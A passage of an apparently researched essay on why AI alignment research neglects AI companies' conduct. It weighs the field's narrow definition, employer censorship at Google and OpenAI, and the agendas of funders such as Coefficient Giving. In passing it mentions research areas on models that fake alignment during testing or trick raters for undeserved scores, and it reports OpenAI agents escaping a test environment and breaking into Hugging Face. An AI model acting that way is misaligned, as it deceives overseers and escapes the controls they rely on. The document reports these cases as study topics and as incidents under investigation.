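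The narrow definition is hardest to defend as a limit on what the field studies when the criticism concerns power. An obedient system makes its owner more powerful, so the owner's character matters more as alignment improves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that a misaligned AI with general intelligence could cause a catastrophe. But they argue that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A researcher who cares only about preventing catastrophe therefore has a reason to study whoever controls the AI. Yet *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that political risk was one of the less common reasons researchers gave for their work. The review also describes the split between technical questions and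 questions of value as "convenient for narrowing the scope" of a paper, but as hiding how the two affect each other.

### Did commerce shape the definition?

If company money shaped the definition of the problem, then the definition is not an alternative explanation to company influence. Dai comes close to this view in her essay, which The Gradient republished. She writes that the problem becomes much more tractable once researchers define it as getting an AI to do what a human wants, and that the solutions then look much like product development. She compares training on raters' preferences to the focus groups that marketers used long before. She calls the companies' need for revenue a "financial sidequest" and argues that it often turns work meant to prevent long-term harm into product development in disguise.

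Dai does not think most people at OpenAI are there to get rich, does not want the companies to stop, and allows that these methods may help with concrete harms. She notes that many people who fear extinction share her doubts about the companies' focus on products. Her evidence is mainly that the methods suit the market, which she finds a bit too coincidental. That is weak evidence about how the methods originated, because a method for making AI do what people want would be commercially useful no matter who invented it or why.

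The history also counts against a purely commercial origin for this view of the problem. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher. When Christiano published his definition, OpenAI was a non-profit and would not release ChatGPT for more than four years. *Concrete Problems* had authors at two universities as well as at Google, and they all put their names to the same account of the problem.

Commercial interests are more likely to have shaped the research that followed. The definition requires an AI to do what "a human" wants without specifying which human. Dai argues that the "we" whose goals count is in practice private companies. All four of the papers from which Smart and colleagues began had authors at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and these companies could pay for the raters and computing power that the work required. Starting from those papers also tilts the sample towards literature that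 follows the companies, so it cannot show how widely the use of preferences has spread beyond them. Most likely, the definition came first and made it easy to leave companies out, and companies then paid for the version of the research that suited them. In that case the definition would be a cause of the silence about companies' conduct, and commercial money would help to explain why the definition lasted.

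### Researchers who think the criticism is mistaken or belongs elsewhere

Some researchers may have considered the criticisms and disagreed with them, or decided that others were better placed to act. Christiano is one of the few who explained such a view at length. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he wrote that solving alignment would let developers choose how their systems behave, customers choose among systems, and regulators decide what to restrict. He had personal opinions about those decisions but did not think it was his business, as an alignment researcher, to push for them.

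In the comments, a reader worried that economies of scale would give a few developers unprecedented power. Christiano agreed that only a few companies would carry out the largest training runs, but he expected competition to keep their profit margins reasonable, since a cartel would be illegal and high prices would attract new competitors. He did not see why these companies should end up much more powerful than the ones that supply their computing power or build on their models. The reader replied that developers could compete on price and still all teach their AIs the same ideology. Christiano thought this would probably be illegal too if it served the companies' preferences rather than their customers', and that it would at least make the companies an obvious political target.

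Christiano gives reasons for his rejection, and critics can test them. The AI Now Institute found that much the same companies were still in the lead in 2025, which counts against the hope that newcomers would dislodge them, although its list left out Chinese developers. Christiano's argument also concerns prices and products, so it does not answer Whittaker's complaint that the companies influence what universities study. A company could charge modest prices and still decide which researchers get computing power.

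Alignment researchers who make a comparable case about data workers are harder to find. The argument that labour law and unions protect workers better than a machine learning paper would is persuasive for supermarket cashiers but less so for data workers. Kenya had no universal minimum wage when Sama's staff were labelling text for OpenAI, so the law left their pay largely to the contract. Researchers who hire raters for a study also help to decide what those raters earn, and can pay them more without waiting for a court or union to act.

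Christiano makes one exception to his neutrality about what companies do. He says developers should not build or deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and that he will campaign for this and, if necessary, help governments intervene. He puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 to 20 per cent. His demand concerns the conduct of companies and, like wages, falls outside the definition of alignment.

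## Employment and research money from AI companies

When Christiano promised to campaign against reckless developers, he was running a non-profit and had left OpenAI nearly two years earlier. Someone still working for a developer would find such a promise harder to keep. According to the explanation from employment, many alignment researchers are paid by AI companies and tend to avoid criticising them because doing so would harm their own interests. If this is right, alignment researchers will write less about companies than they otherwise would, however they define alignment.

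### Censorship, shares and hiring

A company can stop its researchers from publishing a paper, or insist on changes to it. Researchers who expect this may censor themselves. They may also own shares, which would lose value if the company did badly. Or the company may have hired people who were never interested in criticising it.

Each of these leaves different evidence. When a company blocks a paper, there is usually a draft, some emails and an author who objected, whereas self-censorship leaves at most someone's memory of it. Contracts show who owns shares, but not how the shares affect what people think. Hiring patterns can be seen in who works where.

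Owning shares may give a researcher only a weak reason to protect the company's reputation, but the reason is much stronger if the company can take the shares away. An employee with shares worth $2 million would lose $2,000 by publishing an article that lowered the company's value by a tenth of one per cent. If the company responded by cancelling her shares, she would lose the full $2 million. People may also come to think well of a company that is making them rich, and those who give some of the money away can extend the company's influence to the non-profits they support, but both effects are harder to observe.

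Selection at hiring can look like censorship, but censorship reduces the number of critics, while selection alone need not. Suppose 10 of 100 alignment researchers want to study how companies behave, and companies hire 60 of the other 90. Then none of the researchers inside companies publish on company conduct and 25 per cent of those outside do, although nobody has censored anyone.

Real censorship would also make outsiders look more critical than insiders. If companies hired 60 of the 100 without regard to their interests, they would get about 6 of the 10 would-be critics. If they then forbade those 6 to publish on the subject, the share of people studying company conduct would be 0 per cent inside the companies and 10 per cent among the 40 people outside. But only 4 people would be studying it, compared with all 10 in the first case. Selection at hiring can therefore explain where the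 critics work, but it can't by itself explain why the whole field has so few of them, unless students drop the subject in the hope of a company job, which would be a form of self-censorship.

Departures also change which employees remain to do safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. These figures are his own estimate, and he is a critic of the company. If he is right and the most critical people left, OpenAI's remaining staff would have published less criticism even if none of them had changed their minds.

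### Google's review of its researchers' papers

The best-documented dispute over a veto involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, most of them at Google, wrote a paper about large language models, the kind of system that now runs ChatGPT. According to *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), they argued that the models absorb prejudices from their training text, are too large to audit properly, use a great deal of energy, and draw money away from other research. Google, which used its own language model in its search engine, asked Gebru to withdraw the paper.

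Google and Gebru disagree about much of what happened. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints Gebru's email to colleagues and the reply that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she began it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. By her account, her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it. Google would not tell her who had objected, and at first offered only to have her manager read her the objections from a confidential document.

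Dean replied that the authors had given Google one day to review the paper instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for an answer. He said reviewers had found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru said she would leave unless Google named everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

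Even if Dean is right about the deadline and the missing research, Google's managers were judging a criticism of a technology in which Google had a commercial interest. The case is still only partly relevant to alignment research. Gebru worked in AI ethics, and her paper was mainly about language models, not about how Google treats workers or uses its power. The veto also did not stop the paper from coming out the following year. GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product, yet, as Kahn points out, OpenAI's own paper on the model discussed some of the same problems with bias and environmental harm.

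Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had that year added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on papers. The report, published in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), draws on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with current and former staff. Google told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including the oil industry, China, location data, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Because the rule applies before work begins, it could easily discourage researchers from starting. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review, and Google declined to comment.

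Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One involved a paper on alignment, *What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*, which deals with the software that services such as YouTube use to choose what people see. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation. According to Reuters, the published version said instead that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed all references to Google's products.

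Another paper showed that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After Google's reviews and more than 100 emails, the authors removed the discussion of legal risks and Google published the paper. This is direct evidence that a company's review can remove criticism of the company from a paper and leave the technical result in place.

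It is harder to tell how often this happened. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the previous year. Reuters reported three softened papers, which is few by comparison, but it could report only the cases that someone was willing to reveal.

### Exit agreements and publication review at OpenAI

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019 and came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Piper about it. Altman said he had not known about the threat to shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it began releasing former staff from the agreements.

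The threat to former employees' shares could discourage criticism even if no one carried it out, which makes it harder to compare researchers before and after they leave. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to a university in 2022 and wrote nothing critical of the company might have had no criticisms, or she might have been protecting her shares. A study of such moves would underestimate the effect of working for OpenAI, because for some people the pressure continued after they left.

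Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), Brundage said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He seems to have left on good terms. Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

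Brundage's plans are useful evidence because he left OpenAI partly to choose his own subjects. He listed forecasts of AI progress, the regulation of safety and security, economic effects, beneficial uses, policy on AI hardware, and grand strategy. Greater freedom did not lead him to include the pay of data workers, though he may have cared about it and left it to others.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the report. When Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September, he described in a farewell message to colleagues a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of his team also left. These claims come from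 WIRED's anonymous sources, who numbered four according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that they should not avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. He may have meant that the company should help solve the problems it describes, but a manager could also use this principle to hold back a finding that might cause trouble. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reports to the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

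In April 2026 OpenAI published a report on how AI might affect employment. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026) estimates that 18 per cent of US jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, and that a further 24 per cent might see employment decline as their tasks change. Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses. The report is evidence against a general ban on publishing bad news, but it came four months after the WIRED story and does not show how OpenAI treated such work in 2025. In any case, the dispute was about the effects of OpenAI's products on other people's jobs, not about how OpenAI treats its own workers.

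Better evidence of self-censorship comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to take on. If they expected a refusal, they would ask themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" This is one person's memory, and the article does not name any project that he or his colleagues gave up.

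Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that there had been room for research with no commercial use, though he thought this was probably different now. Transformer reports that control tightened at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind around 2022. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety research done outside companies, so it has some interest in a comparison that favours non-profits.

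The dates do not fit well with employment as an explanation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out data workers' pay in 2016, and the InstructGPT paper, which Hilton co-wrote, left out the labellers' wages in March 2022. If Hilton and Transformer are right about when the restrictions tightened, alignment researchers were already writing little about company conduct when they were still fairly free to publish what they liked.

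### What company and university researchers write about

Former employees can describe the pressure on them, but they can't show how much it changed the literature as a whole. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of company and university research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). To find work on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "fairness" and "risk", then used a language model to check the matches, which left 1,178 papers.

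Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for papers with authors at several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half a paper and half the citations. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527, but the company papers had 119,845 citations to the universities' 78,858, an average of 78 per paper compared with 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' total would be higher if the dataset included the main version of the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

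In the example of 100 researchers, if each wrote one paper and received the average number of citations for their kind of employer, the 10 critics outside companies would write 10 per cent of the papers but receive only about 4 per cent of the citations. Selection at hiring would therefore make criticism less prominent without reducing the amount of it.

Strauss and colleagues then used keywords to find papers on subjects where deployed AI might do serious harm. The subjects were medicine, finance, misinformation, errors of fact, copyright, commercial uses such as marketing and recruitment, disclosure and auditing, and behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. They appeared in 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4 per cent and 6 per cent of each group's generative AI papers. But companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16 per cent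 compared with 12 per cent for universities.

Companies and universities differ in how much they study each subject, and the differences fit commercial motives. On misinformation, the universities wrote 53 papers and the companies 8, a much wider gap than in their total output. But the companies wrote 24 papers on errors such as hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and the universities 28, so errors took up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'. Errors annoy customers, which gives companies good reason to study them. Without the papers on errors, the shares would be roughly 3 per cent for companies and 5 per cent for universities. Strauss and colleagues also found that academics now do most of the research on ethics and bias. They attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a preoccupation with catastrophic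 risk.

Even if employment caused the whole gap between company researchers' 4 per cent and academics' 6 per cent, it would explain little of the neglect. If company researchers had written on these subjects as often as academics did, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67, and the share for the two groups together would have risen from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent.

Even this evidence applies only indirectly to criticism of companies, because none of the keywords refers to raters' wages, a community's consent to the use of its language, or market power. "Hiring" is on the list, but as a commercial use of AI, so it picks up papers on software that screens job applicants. Copyright comes closest to the complaint that companies take data without permission, and Strauss and colleagues found just 3 university papers and 2 company papers on it. That is too few to compare rates, but it shows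 that the academics were hardly writing about copyright either. A similar count of papers on data workers' pay would be a better test, and the comparison would be more useful if it included safety non-profits, which Strauss and colleagues left out.

### Company money in universities

Universities and companies might neglect the same subjects because companies also pay for university research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, made this argument and compared the influence of big technology companies on AI research with that of tobacco companies on health research. It likened NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference with technology sponsors, to an imagined conference on tobacco, attended by more than 10,000 health researchers and largely paid for by tobacco companies.

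Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* the Abdallas' finding that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or awards from one. This broad measure counts both an academic who had a short job at Google ten years ago and one whose laboratory would close without Google's grants.

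*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower measure, the funders named in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, while the rest named no funder. The companies' share rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder and the count can miss help such as free computing power or access to a model.

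Companies funded about one in ten conference papers, but their influence may extend further because the papers they fund are cited more. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas do not show that the money caused the difference, since companies may choose to fund people whose work others would have cited anyway.

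A company can change a field without asking researchers to change their views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose honest work happens to suit them and don't interfere with it. The grants help those researchers publish and win promotion, so their way of working spreads.

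Unlike selection at hiring, company funding could reduce critics' share of a field even if no critic loses a grant. As a rough illustration, suppose a field has 100 research groups, 10 of which study company conduct, and each group trains one successor. A company likes the work of 30 of the other 90 groups and pays each of them to train an extra successor. The next generation has 130 groups, and the 10 critical ones make up just under 8 per cent of the field, down from 10 per cent. If the company again funds a third of the others, the critics' share in the following generation is just under 6 per cent.

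Bak-Coleman and colleagues think companies are already distorting technology research. Much of their evidence comes from social media companies, and the clearest examples of selective funding come from older industries such as tobacco and soft drinks. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of selection in alignment research.

Academics who take company money still write about the harm AI does, though they may criticise the companies less harshly than they otherwise would. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers in leading journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies.

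Casper and colleagues are AI safety researchers at universities who criticise companies. They argue that technology companies have an interest in polluting the evidence on which governments rely. They also note that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later carried a note that several of its authors had other affiliations. If employment affects what researchers publish, one would expect academics to write this kind of paper more often than company staff do. But Casper and colleagues' paper is about the companies' influence over regulation, and it doesn't discuss what they pay their data workers.

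### Employees who criticise their employers

The main objection to the employment explanation is that company staff do criticise their employers, sometimes at some risk to themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that bar people from criticising them over AI risks, not to retaliate against those who speak out, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. In July 2026, staff again pressed their employers over catastrophic risk in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

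Other employees voiced their own concerns. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than humans, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In January 2025 another departing OpenAI researcher, Steven Adler, called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025).

Fear of their employers is probably not the main reason why alignment researchers say so little about data workers, since it should also have kept the people who signed "A Right to Warn" quiet. More likely, they spoke about what worried them most. "A Right to Warn" listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but did not mention the pay of the people who label data. Two of those who signed it, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had co-written the InstructGPT paper, so they almost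 certainly knew about these workers.

One reply is that the letter also shows how risky criticism is for employees. All four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous, and only one of the seven named signatories was a current employee of an AI company, Google DeepMind. Leike and Adler spoke out as they left. Employment may therefore lead people to hide their names or wait until they leave before criticizing, without changing what they care about. This only weakens the objection, because former employees could have written about data work and generally did not.

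Another reply is that warning of catastrophe may be an unusually safe way to criticise an AI company. Company leaders give such warnings themselves, and Transformer argues that they do so to present their own companies as the responsible ones, who must build powerful AI before someone worse does. Brundage noted that people often dismiss these warnings as hype when they come from industry. A complaint about wages or copyright does nothing for a company's image and may help someone to sue it. This could explain why a company tolerates general warnings about AI. The explanation is less convincing for criticism that the company itself neglects safety, such as Leike's.

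Employees have also protested about subjects other than catastrophe. According to Kahn, more than 2,200 people at Google signed the open letter against its treatment of Gebru. Signing with thousands of colleagues is safer than publishing a critical paper alone, and the letter was about one of Google's own researchers. But it is evidence that fear does not stop technology workers from objecting to their company's conduct when they feel strongly about it.

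### Wages, data and power

The strongest evidence that employment affects what researchers say publicly concerns the use of other people's data. Google's reviewers had a legal reason to want the discussion of copyright and privacy law removed from the paper on memorised text, and it was removed. Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, left in August 2024 and then told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training on material from the web. He said this was one of his reasons for leaving. OpenAI replied that it uses publicly available data in ways that fair use protects. Ed Newton-Rex had left Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators, over the same issue in November 2023. Meyer remarks that employees of AI companies rarely go public with concerns about copyright.

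Balaji said that his views had changed while he was at OpenAI, so he may have left soon after forming his criticisms. Still, an employee would find it very difficult to accuse a company of breaking the law while working there, particularly when copyright holders are suing it.

The evidence is much weaker for data work. None of these accounts describes a company blocking a paper about what it pays labellers, and the people who left did not take up the subject. Employment may matter more because it limits what outsiders can find out. Companies and their contractors hold the contracts and payslips, and their staff usually owe them confidentiality. Perrigo could report the Kenyan workers' wages because he had internal documents. An academic without such documents would have to survey workers one by one. This helps explain why the literature contains few pay figures, but not why alignment researchers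 so seldom ask for them.

The concentration of power is a more sensitive subject, because a researcher who discusses it is likely to be discussing their employer. Yet OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper with a sentence about the centralisation of power, and there is little direct testimony of companies suppressing work on the subject. The nearest case is Helen Toner's. She sat on OpenAI's board while working at Georgetown University. Meyer recounts that in 2023 Altman criticised her for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Toner left the board that November, when Altman returned as chief executive, but the dispute was about much more than her paper, which had already come out.

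## Philanthropic funding and donors' stakes in AI companies

For most of the field's history, alignment researchers outside AI companies have depended on a few rich donors for funding. Critics give two arguments for how these donors have contributed to the field's silence about company conduct. The agenda-setting argument is that donors decide which questions a researcher can build a career on. The conflict-of-interest argument is that some donors own shares in AI companies and would lose money if research hurt those companies. The two arguments require different evidence, because a donor without shares could still set the agenda.

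### How one donor came to dominate

Dustin Moskovitz became rich as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation called Good Ventures to give the money away. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded, on a project that became Open Philanthropy and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff research causes and recommend grants, most of which Moskovitz and Tuna fund. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, it has directed about $7 billion since 2014. Much of that went to causes such as global health.

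In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and that its own technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with five colleagues.

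According to one person's tally of safety funding from public sources, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, and the OpenAI grant made up about 70 per cent of the 2017 figure. The field's largest donor therefore helped fund one of the companies that critics now accuse of exploiting workers and concentrating power.

In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its safety grants reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training new people. She expects the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. The largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years.

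Very few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient is by far the biggest funder in AI safety and usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient employee who was trying to recruit colleagues estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $30 million would support 150 researchers for a year.

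Even trainees have some influence over which research gets funded. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, assess possible topics by importance, neglect and tractability, try to interest researchers in neglected ones, and draft parts of future calls for proposals under a mentor's guidance.

### What Coefficient asks researchers to study

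Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research is the clearest evidence of what the funder wants alignment researchers to study. Coefficient issued it under its old name and closed it to new applicants in April 2025. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months, on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could propose anything, but proposals in 21 listed areas had priority.

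Five of these areas were about attacking models to expose weaknesses in their training, or finding better ways to train them. Five were about misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during testing. Seven were about understanding what happens inside a model. The other four covered theory, estimating rare failures, clearer thinking about risk, and completely new approaches.

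None of the 21 areas was about how much power companies hold, whose data they take, or what pay and conditions they give their raters. One area covered models that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores, and applicants could use their grants to pay data-labelling companies.

Coefficient said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant as an objective ranking of importance. If so, a subject could be missing just because nobody on a small team had worked on it. The donor would then be setting the agenda without intending to protect companies.

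Other large donors ask for similar work. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, issued its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. Grants could reach $5 million or more per project.

Coefficient Giving does fund work on companies' conduct, however. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, asked for research on policies that leading companies could adopt or that governments could impose on them, including outside audits and incident reporting. It also invited legal work on liability and antitrust, so a lawyer worried about the concentration of power could have applied. But it excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". That would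 have ruled out a study of the wages a monopoly pays, though probably not a study of whether it could seize political control.

The same pattern holds for Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its September 2026 call for people to found new safety organisations. Coefficient's models for these organisations include air accident investigators and independent financial auditors, whose job is to look into what companies do. Redwood has already done similar work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Redwood's part in the investigation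 is evidence that the field is not simply afraid to examine companies.

A smaller programme came closer to the critics' concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient call worth $10 million to $30 million on global health and wellbeing as AI advances. The call covered research, policy and practical programmes, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. A study of how reading graphic text affects Kenyan labellers could plausibly have fitted. But the money came from Coefficient's work on global health, so an alignment researcher would have had to look outside the usual calls to find it.

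### Foundations that fund work on labour and power

Other foundations fund the subjects that are missing from the alignment funding calls. Timnit Gebru founded the research institute DAIR in December 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. DAIR has since supported the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate and describe their own working conditions.

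In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative whose five priorities include labour and the economy. These groups can therefore fund research like that of the AI Now Institute, which lists labour and market competition among its research areas.

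Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year, to be divided among education, culture, democracy, security and labour. Coefficient committed three and a half times that amount to AI safety in 2025.

This fits the agenda-setting argument, since researchers with different funders study different things. But the same result could arise if researchers choose funders who already share their interests. Someone who cares about labellers' pay would naturally apply to Ford, and someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI would apply to Coefficient. Following people who changed funders but kept the same kind of employer would be a better test. Gebru changed both at once, and she had studied the social harms of AI long before she left Google, so her case can't separate the effect of her funding from that of her job or her interests.

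If Ford already pays for research on labour, a donor who looks for neglected problems can reasonably spend its money elsewhere. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gives a similar reason for not spending more on American causes, which he thinks other donors already serve comparatively well. This would explain why Coefficient leaves data work to others, but not why researchers who hire raters with Coefficient's money need not say what they paid them.

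### Government money

If private donors set the agenda, we should expect publicly funded alignment researchers to study company conduct more often than donor-funded ones. Governments have started to fund enough safety research to test this.

According to the funding compilation, which runs to June 2026, governments overtook philanthropists around 2023, as Britain and then other countries set up national safety institutes. But this result depends heavily on what the compilation counts. One person assembled it from 79 grants and programmes with publicly stated amounts, worth $764 million in total. Of that, about $339 million came from governments and $415 million from philanthropists, so philanthropists are still ahead over the whole period. Some of the government figures are budgets that ministers announced, which may differ from actual spending.

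The compilation lists only $177 million of these grants as coming from Open Philanthropy over more than a decade. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than the compilation records from all governments in all years. Coefficient's total includes security and training work and counts commitments rather than payments, so it isn't quite comparable with the compilation's figures. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that governments have replaced private donors as the field's main source of money.

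Government programmes don't seem to fund different questions either. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million. It seeks ideas from complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, along with work on understanding and monitoring models, none of which concerns what the developers pay, own or control.

The programmes that Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* suggested to applicants included the institute's Systemic AI Safety grants, which had a broader scope. These grants supported research on how to protect the institutions and infrastructure that come to rely on AI. That subject would cover a hospital's use of a faulty system, but not the wages of the people who labelled the system's data.

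A government with no shares to protect asks much the same technical questions as Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmakers, so the field's definition of its problem seems to explain its limited attention to company conduct better than private donors' preferences do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because governments and private donors share money and people. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences were among the Alignment Project's first partners, and Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute before Coefficient backed his new organisation. Public officials may ask the same questions as private donors because they rely on the same experts.

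Governments might also avoid the subject for their own reasons. Ministers want AI companies to invest in their countries, and safety institutes need the companies to give them access to new models. Officials may therefore be reluctant to fund a study of how those companies treat their contractors.

### How far agenda-setting explains the silence

The field's definition seems to have come before the money. When Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems* in 2016, Open Philanthropy was spending under $7 million a year on technical safety. Two of them were advising Open Philanthropy the following year, which suggests that researchers influenced the donor at least as much as it influenced them. Bostrom's account of the control problem is older than *Concrete Problems*.

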